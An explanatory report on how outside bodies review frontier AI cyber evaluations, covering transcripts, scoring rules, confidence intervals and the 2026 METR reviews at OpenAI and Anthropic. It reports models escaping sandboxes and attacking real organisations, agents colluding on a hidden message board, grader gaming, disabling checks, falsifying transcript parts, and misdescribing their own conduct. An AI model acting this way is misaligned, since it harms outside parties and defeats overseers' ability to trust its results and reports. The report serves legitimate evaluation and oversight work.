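# Independent review of frontier AI cyber evaluations: transcripts, redaction and outside evaluators

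## Cyber evaluations, their transcripts and the parties to a review

A cyber evaluation tests how well an AI model can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. Developers, the companies that train the models, run these tests on their own models and report the results themselves. In an independent review, an outside body examines the developer's result, or the model's behaviour during the test, and reports its own conclusions. The subject drew wide attention in July 2026, when OpenAI and then Anthropic disclosed that models under evaluation had broken into the systems of real organisations. In both cases, the developer held most of the evidence about what the models had done and why.

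### Why developers test with the safeguards off

Skill at finding security flaws helps both defenders and attackers, so developers want to know how much of it a new model has before release. OpenAI wrote in its August 2026 technical report on the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, that it tests models before release to learn what they can do and decide what safeguards they need. Anthropic described the same purpose in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic began in February 2025 with a set of 40 challenges. Its July 2026 review covered 141,006 attempts, counting only those in which it thought the model could have reached the internet.

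A released model has several layers of protection. Some are outside the model, such as classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and answers and block dangerous ones) and monitoring of use. Another is training that teaches the model to refuse. Developers remove at least the classifiers during a cyber evaluation. If a classifier stops an attempt, the developer learns that the classifier works but not whether the model could have finished the task, which determines how good the classifier has to be.

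"Safeguards off" can mean different things. Anthropic's models ran without classifiers or the usual monitoring but kept their safety training. In its first disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its models had "reduced cyber refusals" and no production classifiers. Anyone comparing two developers' scores needs to know which safeguards each developer removed.

Anthropic acknowledged that the practice is safe only if the test environment keeps the model from getting out. Developers therefore run these evaluations in a sandbox, a computer environment that they intend to isolate from their own systems and the public internet.

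### One attempt, step by step

Many cyber evaluations use capture-the-flag tasks, which human security specialists also train on. The model must break into a target and retrieve a hidden string, the flag, to prove that it got in. The following invented example is far easier than anything a developer would use today, but it shows the parts of such a task.

Suppose the target is a made-up museum. Two virtual machines share a closed network. The model works from one, and the other serves as the museum's web server. The flag is on an old page of opening hours that the museum forgot to take down.

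The attempt opens with two messages that the model did not write. A system message sets out its role and the tools it may use, and a second message tells it to find the flag on the museum's server and submit it. The model then writes that the server probably has a front page and that it should start there. This text, which a model writes before it acts or answers, is its chain of thought. Next, the model makes a tool call, a request in a fixed format that the surrounding software carries out, to fetch the front page. The software returns the output, which is the text of the page and includes a note that the opening hours have moved. The model reasons that the old page may still exist, asks for it, and gets it. Two strings on it look like flags. The model submits the first, which is wrong, and then the second. The scorer, the program or model that decides whether an attempt succeeded, compares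 the second string with the answer on file and records a success.

Real attempts follow the same loop for much longer. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models, described its version in *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*. The model had five tools: one for running Python code, a command line, two for taking compiled programs apart, and one for submitting flags. It could submit any number of flags. If it produced a message without a tool call, the software inserted a prompt urging it to continue. The attempt ended when the model submitted the correct flag, filled its context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) or used 2.5 million tokens (the small chunks of text that models read and write). At each step, the software fed the earlier messages back to the model, but not its earlier reasoning.

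A run is one attempt by one model instance at one task. UK AISI gave nine models ten attempts at each of 71 tasks, for a total of 6,390 runs. The public usually sees only a pass rate. Pass@10, for example, is the share of tasks that a model solved at least once in ten attempts, so a model that solved a task once gets the same credit for it as a model that solved it all ten times.

The rules for success also vary. Anthropic's tasks did not prescribe a method. ExploitGym, the set of tasks that OpenAI's models were attempting when they broke into Hugging Face, required the model to use only one specified weakness. If the museum task had such a rule, the scorer would have to compare the two strings and also establish how the model got the flag.

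### What the transcript contains and what it lacks

A transcript is the stored record of a run. For the museum, it would hold, in order, the two opening messages, each stretch of reasoning, the page requests, the text that came back and both submissions. UK AISI's transcripts mostly ran to between 100 and 800 messages. Those from the Hugging Face incident were far longer, often many millions of tokens each, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

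The chain of thought is the closest thing in a transcript to an explanation, but how far to trust it is an open question. The Record's *Anthropic says its AI hacked real-world companies in three incidents* summarised Anthropic's research as finding that a model's account of its own reasoning is "rarely accurate". That is a stronger claim than the sentence the article then quoted, that advanced reasoning models "very often hide their true thought processes". It is also stronger than the working view Anthropic set out in September 2026. Its researchers warned that models do not always write down everything they are thinking, but they still trusted the chain of thought, and models' answers to follow-up questions, more than they trusted their newer methods.

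Other evidence, such as network logs, is not in the transcript. These logs record which machines exchanged data and are kept in a separate file. Suppose the invented museum shared its name with a real one and the closed network had a gap. The model's request might then fetch a page from the real museum, and the transcript would contain a request followed by a page of text, as before. Something similar happened in one of Anthropic's incidents, where a fictional company had the same name as a real website.

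Transcripts also omit the configuration of the environment. A transcript includes the developer's statement to the model that it has no internet access, but not the setting that determines whether this is true. In all four of Anthropic's incidents the statement was false, and the company discovered this only when it reviewed its transcripts afterwards. A reader can therefore sometimes infer a fault in the environment from the outputs, but needs the configuration files to confirm it and find out how long it lasted.

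The scorer's code is a third gap. In the OpenAI case, the models' reasoning described a scorer that would read their transcripts to check whether they had used the permitted weakness. METR understands that OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. Someone with only the transcripts would have formed a detailed but mistaken picture of how the test worked.

A transcript records the text a model produces but not its activations, the large arrays of numbers it computes while producing that text. Anthropic's researchers studied the activations separately, using tools that translate them into words, and cautioned that one of these tools can invent things. Such work requires the model itself as well as the transcript.

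The full evaluation log gives a reviewer somewhat more information than the transcripts, which are one part of it. In Inspect, UK AISI's software for running evaluations, the log also includes the model's name and settings, the number of tokens it used, and the expected answer and score for each attempt. But by default, according to UK AISI's *Log Files*, part of the Inspect manual, the software keeps the raw requests and responses between it and the model only for the first few calls and for calls that end in an error. This could hinder a later check, because a reviewer can see the rest only if someone changes the setting before the run. Evaluators can also correct a score later, and the log then keeps the original value and has a place for the editor's name and reason.

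### The parties

OpenAI and Anthropic are the developers in the 2026 cases. Irregular is an evaluation vendor, a firm that builds or runs tests for a developer. It built the environments in which Anthropic's models reached the internet. METR is an independent evaluator, which means it reaches and reports its own conclusions about a developer's models or claims. UK AISI does much of the same work but is part of the UK government.

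An evaluator from outside the developer is not necessarily independent. OpenAI engaged CrowdStrike, a security company, to validate key findings of OpenAI's own inquiry, which appeared in OpenAI's report. METR and Redwood Research, both outside research organisations, worked together and published under their own names, although OpenAI could redact non-public information first.

One body can also hold two roles. Anthropic wrote that its outside partners create evaluations, help run them and provide independent assessments of its models, so the same firm may build a test and judge the model that takes it. When Anthropic disclosed its incidents in July, Irregular was already investigating them itself, although they had occurred in environments it had built. That investigation should not count as an outside review of Irregular's work, though it may well be thorough and honest. UK AISI combines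 different roles. It maintains testing software and runs tests with it, and it has reported an incident during its own testing of Claude Mythos 5, one of the Anthropic models involved in the July disclosure.

### Running a test, checking a test, investigating an incident

People use "independent evaluation" for at least three different jobs, and each needs different evidence.

An evaluator that runs its own test chooses the tasks and needs access to the model but not to the developer's records. UK AISI does this when it tests models on its private set of capture-the-flag tasks. The result is a second measurement, but even if it agreed with the developer's, that would not show that the developer had run its own test properly.

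A reviewer checks whether the records of someone else's test support the published figure. This requires the transcripts, the configuration, the scorer, and the rule used to turn individual results into that figure. In principle, it does not require running the model.

An incident investigation starts from something that went wrong and tries to establish what the model did and why. METR has argued that companies should log such incidents systematically and look more deeply into the worst of them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported that METR wants these investigations to establish the "motives" behind the misbehaviour and how training and deployment gave rise to them, ideally with independent researchers doing the work. METR's investigation at OpenAI did not cover the extent of the security breach, the effectiveness of OpenAI's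 safeguards or its plans for repair, which a security auditor would have examined first.

Reviews of a model's behaviour and reviews of the test itself can overlap. While investigating the behaviour of OpenAI's models, METR reported an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs cannot be exploited through the intended weakness. This affects how any score on the test should be interpreted, whether or not the model misbehaved.

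### The disclosures of 2026

- July 21, 2026: OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, which, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), had reported an intrusion by AI agents the week before without knowing which model was behind it.
- July 30, 2026: Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during evaluations, and said that it was discussing an outside review with METR.
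- August 26, 2026: OpenAI published its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, and METR and Redwood Research published theirs without having seen OpenAI's.
- September 9, 2026: Anthropic published a longer assessment of its models' behaviour, in which it announced a signed agreement with METR and disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which, as Infosecurity Magazine reported, its first search had missed.

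## Why a reported score cannot be checked without the transcripts

A pass rate is the number of runs counted as successes divided by the total number of runs counted. Someone decides which runs go into each number, and readers cannot tell from the published percentage what those decisions were.

Suppose a developer reports that its model passed 40 of 100 runs on a set of capture-the-flag tasks. A reviewer reads all 100 transcripts and finds that in 6 of the passes, the model got the flag by a shortcut that the rules forbade. In 9 of the failures, the target machine never started, so the model had nothing to break into. The pass rate then depends on how the reviewer counts those 15 runs.

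| The 6 shortcuts | The 9 broken runs | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count as passes | Count as failures | 40/100 = 40.0% (as reported) |
| Count as passes | Dropped | 40/91 = 44.0% |
| Count as failures | Count as failures | 34/100 = 34.0% |
| Count as failures | Dropped | 34/91 = 37.4% |
| Dropped | Dropped | 34/85 = 40.0% |

Counting runs that used shortcuts as failures makes sense if the rules were clear, since the model could have tried to solve the task properly and did something else. If the question is whether the model could have solved the task properly, it makes sense to drop those runs, because they don't show whether it could. One could also argue for keeping them as passes because a real attacker follows no rules, but the score would then no longer measure the skill the task's designers meant to test.

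The 40.0 per cent in the last row matches the reported figure only because the 15 doubtful runs happened to have the same pass rate as the other 85. A second evaluator who repeated the test properly and also got 40 per cent might declare the developer's figure confirmed without finding either fault.

Models sometimes fail a task because they refuse to do it, so a low score can understate what they are able to do. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes a capture-the-flag test on which models scored unexpectedly low. When the researchers read a few of the transcripts, they found that the models had declined key steps, often calling them "too dangerous", or had stopped halfway.

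### One model, three time horizons

METR (2026) had to make the same kind of choice when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, before release. It measured the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human, in hours, when the model completes tasks of that length half the time. The tasks involved software development rather than hacking. METR counted a run as cheating if the model exploited a fault in the test environment or used a strategy the task disallowed. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

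METR's standard method, which scores cheating runs as failures, gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95 per cent confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Scoring those runs as successes raised the estimate above 270 hours, and discarding them gave an estimate of 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400 hours).

The choice moved the pass rate by at most ten points in the invented case, but here it multiplied the result by more than 20. A time horizon depends heavily on the longest tasks, where a model begins to fail, and METR had no data for several of these after discarding the cheating runs. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the tasks take people between a few minutes and a day, so a figure of 270 hours is far beyond the length of any task METR had tested. The lowest estimate would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude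 Mythos, both Anthropic models, while the highest would put it well ahead of both.

METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, so the outside evaluator had to rely partly on the developer's numbers. If METR had published only the 11.3-hour figure, as its standard method would have allowed, readers could not have known that METR did not consider it robust.

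The amount of cheating also depends on the test. METR believes that the wording of the instructions can affect how much a model cheats. *CheatBench* (2026), a set of tasks for measuring cheating, found that task framing, the tools a model may use, the grader's behaviour and the surrounding software all changed the results.

### What CAISI found in its own records

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, searched its past evaluations for cheating and published the results in late 2025. The account, by Hamin and Edelman, defines cheating as solving a task by exploiting a gap between what the test should measure and how its designers implemented it. It distinguishes "solution contamination", in which the model gets hold of the answer, from "grader gaming", in which the model satisfies the scorer without doing the task. The definition does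 not depend on what the model understands because, as CAISI's *Background* explains, a score loses its meaning whenever a solution departs from the evaluator's intent, even if nobody told the model the rule.

CAISI had too many transcripts for people to read, so it gave each one to three AI reviewers, according to its *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025). The reviewers also received the original score, the intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat on that test. Each reviewer rated its confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI reported detections with an average rating of at least 5. People then confirmed every case in which cheating had produced a success. The rates below are minimums because the reviewers could have missed other cases.

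| Test | How models cheated | Logs with a success due to cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (capture-the-flag) | Found flags or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | Looked up newer versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks so that the code passed | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's internal version (exploiting known flaws) | Crashed the server without using the specified flaw | 4.8% |

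These percentages pool all the models, which makes the problem look smaller than it was for some of them. CAISI found that OpenAI's o4-mini had passed five bug-fixing tasks by tailoring its code to the tests, and found no such cases for the other models. Those five are 1.0 per cent of o4-mini's 498 tasks, five times the pooled rate. On Cybench, GPT-5 accounted for three of the four cases and o3 for the fourth. Even a low overall rate can therefore distort a close comparison between two models.

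On CVE-Bench, by contrast, several models cheated on the same few of its 15 tasks, which points to faults in those tasks. Some of them required the model to make a server stop responding by exploiting a particular flaw. The scorer checked only whether the server had stopped responding, so a model could pass by overwhelming the server with data. CAISI's instructions also did not tell the models that they had to use the specified flaw.

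Failed attempts to cheat were much more common. Every model CAISI tested on Cybench tried to guess at least one flag, but no guess succeeded. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported in July 2026 that every model it had examined sometimes tried to cheat in cyber tasks. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rate for GPT-5.4 as 14.1 per cent. Attempts matter for judging how a model behaves, but only successful cheating inflates a score. UK AISI reads transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, and as far as it knows, no successful cheating has affected those results.

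Asking the model what it did is a poor substitute for reading the transcripts. When UK AISI questioned models about their attempts, the models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time.

Reported rates are far higher under a stricter standard. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) cites work by Cao, Driouich and Thomas in which 27 to 78 per cent of reported successes reached the correct result but broke the required procedure. The gap between their figures and CAISI's may also have other causes, since they come from different studies, but a published cheating rate is hard to interpret without knowing how cheating was defined.

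Broken tasks can raise or lower a score. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis et al., 2026) reports research tasks whose answers were in the files given to the model, and a scorer that rejected "light blue" because it expected "blue". Other cases were harder to judge. In one CVE-Bench run, Claude Opus 4.6 passed by using a secret key that it apparently remembered from its training data. A real attacker could also know a published key, so the pass may be fair, but the run does not show that the model could have found the key on its own. The human grader and both AI reviewers recorded the run only as a potential violation.

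A model will fail an impossible task regardless of its skill, and it may also try to cheat. UK AISI once misconfigured a cyber task, which made it impossible to solve, and the model being tested tried to get into the institute's evaluation infrastructure instead. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

### How much ten attempts can show

Even if every run is sound, a score based on only a few runs has a wide margin of error. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, describes The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts.

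The obvious summary is a success rate of 30 per cent, but a model with a somewhat higher or lower underlying rate could easily have finished three times in ten. A confidence interval gives the range of underlying rates that fit the result reasonably well. For small numbers of runs, statisticians often use the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of runs, and z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. With p = 0.3 and n = 10, the interval for the model's true success rate runs from about 11 to 60 per cent. Thirty successes in 100 runs would narrow it to between 22 and 40 per cent. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's federal innovation department (ISED), gives a similar example, in which 83 correct answers out of 100 yield an interval of 74 to 89 per cent. It proposes that almost all evaluations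 report such a range.

It is just as easy to read too much into a string of failures. If a model fails all ten attempts at a task, the Wilson interval for its success rate still reaches 28 per cent, so the result does not show that the model is incapable of the task.

UK AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, twice as many as the earlier version. This difference could be due to chance. The interval for 6 in 10 runs from 31 to 83 per cent and overlaps heavily with the earlier version's, and two equally good versions would differ by three or more completions in roughly a quarter of such comparisons. UK AISI had other evidence of progress, because the newer version also finished a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which the earlier one had never completed.

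Transcripts show how far a model got in each attempt, which a count of completions leaves out. The earlier version of Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Transcripts also show where a model failed, which can change how the failure is interpreted. Cooling Tower represents an attack on operational technology, the systems that control industrial equipment. The earlier version got stuck in the ordinary office network that came first, so UK AISI did not conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems.

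A confidence interval accounts only for chance variation. For the invented developer's 40 passes in 100, the interval is 31 to 50 per cent, and it would be just as wide if all 100 runs were sound. It also assumes that the runs are independent. Ten attempts at each of ten tasks give less information about performance on new tasks than single attempts at 100 tasks, because attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. *New Report*, from NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, warns that common ways of reporting benchmarks can mix up different notions of performance and misstate the uncertainty. A reviewer who has the result of every run, labelled by task, can recalculate the interval.

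### The evidence a reviewer needs

The headline score looks normal despite most of these faults. To rule them out, a reviewer needs the transcripts and several records not included in them.

| Evidence | What the reviewer can rule out with it |
|---|---|
| Transcripts of every run, including discarded ones | Hidden shortcuts, refusals and faults, and a selection of favourable runs |
| System and task prompts | Hints to the model, and missing or contradictory rules |
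| Exact model version | A score that belongs to an earlier or later version |
| Safeguards on or off | Failures that came from refusals or blocked requests |
| Budgets for tokens, time and steps | Failures that came from an early cut-off, and unequal treatment of models |
| Number of attempts and the counting rule | A high figure that comes from taking the best of many attempts |
| Environment and network settings | Answers from the internet, targets that never worked, and unrealistically weak defences |
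| Scorer code | Credit for false successes and rejection of correct solutions |
| Known broken tasks | A score that impossible or trivially easy tasks have shifted |

Discarded runs are easy to overlook because there are good reasons to discard them. Dubois and colleagues removed empty and incomplete runs before analysing their own logs, which is ordinary data cleaning. But suppose the invented developer had started 120 runs, dropped 20 that crashed, and counted 40 successes in the remaining 100. If the model caused the crashes, the correct rate is 40/120, or 33.3 per cent. If the infrastructure failed, 40/100 may be right. A reviewer can only tell which happened by reading the discarded transcripts.

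A developer might also adjust the prompts several times and report the last version. This is often legitimate, since a clumsy prompt can hide what a model can do. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI institutes, recommends that evaluators record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. The guidance excludes agent evaluations from its scope but states that its practices apply to many of them.

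A result can also depend on the token budget. UK AISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt at The Last Ones, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit. For three of the older models on the same chart, the results up to 10 million tokens come from 15 runs each, but the results beyond that come from only five.

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. The benchmark's documentation did not clearly say which setting to use, and CAISI learned of the discrepancy from transcripts that the other evaluators had posted. Internet access can make a large difference to scores. CAISI reports that models' performance fell by about 15 per cent when Scale AI, another evaluator, blocked a site that hosted many benchmarks. Practice still varies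 between governments. For cyber tests, CAISI now permits software installation and access to a list of approved sites, while UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes tests with access to the open internet and some safety filters disabled.

The scorer itself also needs to be examined. CVE-Bench's creators changed how the benchmark grades some attacks after they found loopholes in it. In *CVE-Bench v2.0*, ddkang, one of the creators, writes that they wanted an agent to receive a success if and only if it completes the task.

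Some of the other items are already in the evaluation log. *Transect* (2026), a tool for examining long agent runs, can extract them, along with any record of human help during the run. Other evidence may never have reached the log. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) compared its own reading of agents' records with a benchmark's published audit. It flagged 10 of the 11 runs that the auditors had judged to be cheating. In the run it missed, the decisive script was absent from the record.

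There is not yet a settled standard for which of these items a developer should hand over or publish. When CAISI asked for comments on draft guidance in early 2026, its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent practices for valid and transparent evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

### When a sample or a summary is enough

Reading every transcript is often impractical, even with AI tools, and for some claims it is unnecessary. Mohl and colleagues calculated that a person who reads about 75 transcripts and finds no violations can rule out a violation rate of 5 per cent or more. They assumed that a human reader notices 80 per cent of violations. At a true rate of 5 per cent, the reader then has a 4 per cent chance of finding a violation in each transcript, so the chance of finding none in 75 is 0.96⁷⁵, or just under 5 per cent. Estimating the actual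 rate takes about 200 transcripts.

The calculation works only for a random sample, so the reviewer, not the developer, should draw the sample after the runs are complete. Dubois and colleagues also recommend looking at suspicious cases, such as successes that took very few steps or runs that hit a limit. Checking these cases is a better way to find faults, but it makes faults look more common than they are unless the reviewer corrects for how the cases were chosen.

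A sample of this size will usually miss rare cheating. At the rate CAISI found on Cybench, 0.3 per cent, a reader of 75 transcripts has about a one in six chance of finding a single case. Missing it hardly affects an average over thousands of runs, because removing the false successes would lower the pass rate by only 0.3 points, but it can substantially change a result based on a few runs. If one of Mythos Preview's three completions had been illegitimate, its score would have fallen from 3 in 10 to 2 in 10, so a reviewer should read all ten transcripts. A sample gives even weaker support to a claim that a model never did something dangerous. Anthropic's July review found three incidents among 141,006 attempts, and a random sample of a few hundred transcripts would almost certainly have contained none of them.

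A summary can be enough for a reader who wants to interpret a score and trusts whoever read the transcripts, but it should at least let the reader apply a different counting rule. METR's three figures do this for GPT-5.6 Sol. *OWE-Bench* (2026), an engineering benchmark, provides more detail. AI reviewers read every run, people checked each finding, and the published audit data list every deliberate attempt to exploit the test with its score. The data also include 11 borderline cases that the benchmark did not count, so a stricter reader can add them.

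Cyber evaluators will often have to settle for partial disclosure, since their tasks and transcripts can contain working attacks. Where an evaluator cannot share transcripts, CAISI suggests publishing the configurations and the method of review. ISED suggests describing how the evaluator built and validated the tasks, perhaps with artificial examples, and giving trusted bodies more detail than the public. However, nobody can use a summary alone to find a shortcut the model took if the summary's writer missed it or left it out.

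## Agreeing the questions, the access and the time

A developer's account of an incident usually contains several claims, and a reviewer may need different evidence for each. According to The Decoder's summary, OpenAI said that its agents had acted on their own when they broke into Hugging Face to steal the solutions to a cybersecurity benchmark. To check this, an outsider would have to find out which models took part, what instructions they had and what they were looking for. OpenAI's records contain the models' names and instructions. It is harder to establish what the models were looking for, because the outsider has to read their reasoning, decide how far to trust it and, ideally, run the models again.

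Before a review starts, the developer and the reviewer have to agree which questions the review will answer, what the reviewer may see and how long it has. The investigation by METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI is an unusually well documented example, because METR published the terms along with the findings.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July 2026, OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym in separate runs that it meant to keep isolated from one another. According to METR, about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on an improvised message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Roughly 95 per cent of the attackers were instances of an unreleased research model, and nearly all the others were GPT-5.6 Sol.

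Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were responsible. On July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to find out whether the intrusion had affected its own data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Three days later, OpenAI found evidence against its own agents.

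METR and Redwood concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. The agents already had a way to produce the flags, so they had little need to steal answers. This finding changed the accepted account of the attack, and METR might never have looked into the agents' motive if the two sides had agreed only to establish what the agents did.

### The seven questions

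METR and OpenAI reached their agreement on July 29, and the work began at 6:30 that evening. The team was Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra from METR and Ryan Greenblatt from Redwood. Six of the seven agreed questions closely resembled questions in a proposal for such investigations that METR had published the day before. OpenAI asked for the question about ExploitGym. The table shortens each question and lists the evidence a full answer would need and the evidence the team had.

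| Agreed question | Evidence for a full answer | What the team had |
|---|---|---|
| Which models took part, and did OpenAI use them internally, only test them, or never intend them for release? | Records that identify the model in each run, and documents on its intended use | Transcripts sorted by model, and OpenAI's statement that the main one was a research model not meant for production |
| What prompts and instructions did the agents receive? | The opening messages of each run | Transcripts |
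| What were the agents' key actions, and in what order? | Transcripts with the time of each action | Transcripts with approximate start and end times, from which the team estimated the rest |
| What was the agents' reasoning, and how did it change? | Raw chains of thought, and permission to run the models | Raw chains of thought, but no way to run the main model |
| Did the agents actively conceal what they did? | Transcripts, and separate logs that the agents could not alter | Transcripts, but no direct access to data on OpenAI's infrastructure |
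| Did different instances collaborate, and how? | The agents' messages, matched to the transcripts of those who wrote and read them | All the main board's messages by the end of the first visit, but most of the matching transcripts only on the third |
| Did ExploitGym contribute to the behaviour? | The tasks, and new runs on tasks that the models could solve | Transcripts, and an estimate by ExploitGym's creators of how many tasks were impossible |

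The question was fair, although a developer has an obvious interest in asking one that might shift some of the blame to a test built by others. METR's answer was a qualified yes. An impossible task pushes an agent to look widely for ways to cheat, and the kind of task in ExploitGym led the agents towards the system where they found one another.

The question about instructions shows why it helps to agree the list of questions in advance. Forlini noted that OpenAI's report on the incident left out the prompt its researchers had used. METR had agreed to answer that question, so it reported that the instructions included a warning that any approach other than the specified weakness would count as a failure. METR added that agents on the message board may also have treated requests from other agents as instructions.

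### What the terms left out

OpenAI set the review period as June 26 to July 13. It said that a model first gained administrator access to the software behind the message board on June 26, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on July 13. METR's transcripts supported the end date, but checking the reason for the start date was out of scope. Virtually all the transcripts came from July 7 or later, so the period covered in practice was shorter.

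Important events fell outside these dates. At the Black Hat security conference in August, OpenAI staff said that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and that the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems had continued after July 13. Several researchers also told METR that the models generally tended to set up such boards. METR could report this in a footnote, but the agreement excluded the question of whether the incident was part of a wider pattern.

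The terms also excluded the causes of the behaviour in training, which limited how much METR could explain. METR found that agents often helped one another with no benefit to their own task. One OpenAI researcher suggested that this might be because OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in some cases. METR could not test this suggestion without examining the training.

The review also excluded the question of whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Reviewers cannot answer that from the transcripts alone, which record only the circumstances that arose. The review did not cover the safeguards, the breach, the repairs, OpenAI's own investigation or the claims in its report.

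METR had proposed much more for a full investigation. According to The Decoder, it wanted outside researchers to be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. It also wanted them to receive complete transcripts or working copies of the environments, interview staff, and use AI classifiers to search the training data for earlier examples. For an even deeper inquiry, METR suggested ablation tests, in which the developer retrains the model without some of its training data to see whether the behaviour changes. These tests would address the causes directly, but retraining a large model is expensive. METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months and that a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner. The work at OpenAI was closer to a narrower investigation.

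### Three visits

The original plan was for two days at OpenAI's offices. The researchers began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and about 150,000 entries from the message board. When they asked for more, OpenAI supplied about 200 further transcripts and all 1.2 million entries, but the full set of entries arrived late on the final day. METR wrote in the draft it submitted on August 1 that it could not draw confident conclusions.

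On August 3, METR sent OpenAI a proposal for broader data, but said it was willing to continue with the data it had as long as its report described the gaps. OpenAI chose that option, saying that the rest would take substantially longer to assemble, and invited the METR team back to learn how OpenAI had chosen the existing data.

During the second visit, on August 5 and 6, the researchers worked out roughly when each action had happened and began matching messages to the agents that had written them. They better understood how agents had reasoned about the ethics of the attack, but still could not tell how sophisticated the coordination had been. The matching also suggested that their transcripts covered only a minority of the attack. OpenAI repeated the analysis on a larger sample, estimated the share at about 30 per cent, and invited the team back to study a fuller set.

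On August 15 and 16, the team received about 1,200 transcripts. It already had some of them, so its total came to about 1,300. With these it could work out the order of events in the agents' large joint projects. It also discovered that agents had falsified small parts of some transcripts, and that a word the researchers had taken for a phase of one project was the name of an agent, usually one that had organised much of the work.

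A report published after the first visit would have contained none of this. But the extra visits were not in the original terms, and OpenAI could have declined to offer them. According to METR, OpenAI offered the third because METR had stated in its second draft that the transcripts were incomplete. OpenAI had agreed at the start that METR could describe the scope and terms of the work in general language, and METR had insisted on a clear account of the gaps as a condition for continuing. OpenAI therefore had to choose between providing more data and letting METR report how much was missing. An evaluator that cannot secure broad access at the start should at least secure the right to describe what it did not get.

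The six days on the premises were part of a four-week process that included drafting and several rounds of comments from OpenAI. How much the team could do in those days also depended on practical details that are easy to leave out of an agreement. The team used GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, but OpenAI's cyber classifiers interfered with this until OpenAI provided the model without them. OpenAI also raised the limit on how much text the team could process, from 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit to 400 million on the third.

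The team spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers about the agents' behaviour and how OpenAI had put the data together. It never gained access to the main model. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either. Restricting access to a model that has just broken into another company makes sense for security. But it meant METR could not use resampling, which involves restarting a model from a chosen point in a transcript, often with edited evidence, to see whether it acts differently. METR could report the reasons the agents had written down, but could not test whether the main model would have acted differently in other circumstances. Future agreements could require the developer to keep such a model available for supervised experiments.

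### The agreement with Anthropic

The terms Anthropic announced in September 2026 are broader. METR may examine transcripts from outside the period of the four incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can agree to extend it.

There is also far less to read about each incident. The four incidents involved seven runs, each by a single model instance working for between about 10 and 34 hours. METR has eight weeks to review them, whereas at OpenAI it initially had two days to review an attack by hundreds of agents. It can use the extra time to look for similar behaviour elsewhere, which the OpenAI terms did not allow. Anthropic has said it had already seen milder forms of the same problems in its models, and METR could check that claim against the wider set of transcripts.

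Explicit permission to share confidential information matters because staff who are unsure what is allowed will probably say less. Anthropic wrote that it intended to give METR as much time as METR considered necessary, but if an extension requires mutual agreement, Anthropic can still refuse one.

In August, before the investigation began, Anthropic found the set of transcripts containing the fourth incident while it was gathering material to share with METR.

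As of November 23, METR's list of posts contained no report on the four incidents. If the eight weeks began when Anthropic announced the agreement, they ended on November 4, but METR may have needed an extension or still been drafting. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which came out on November 5, concerns how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, it is separate from METR's inquiry into the hacking incidents.

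### Levels of access to a model

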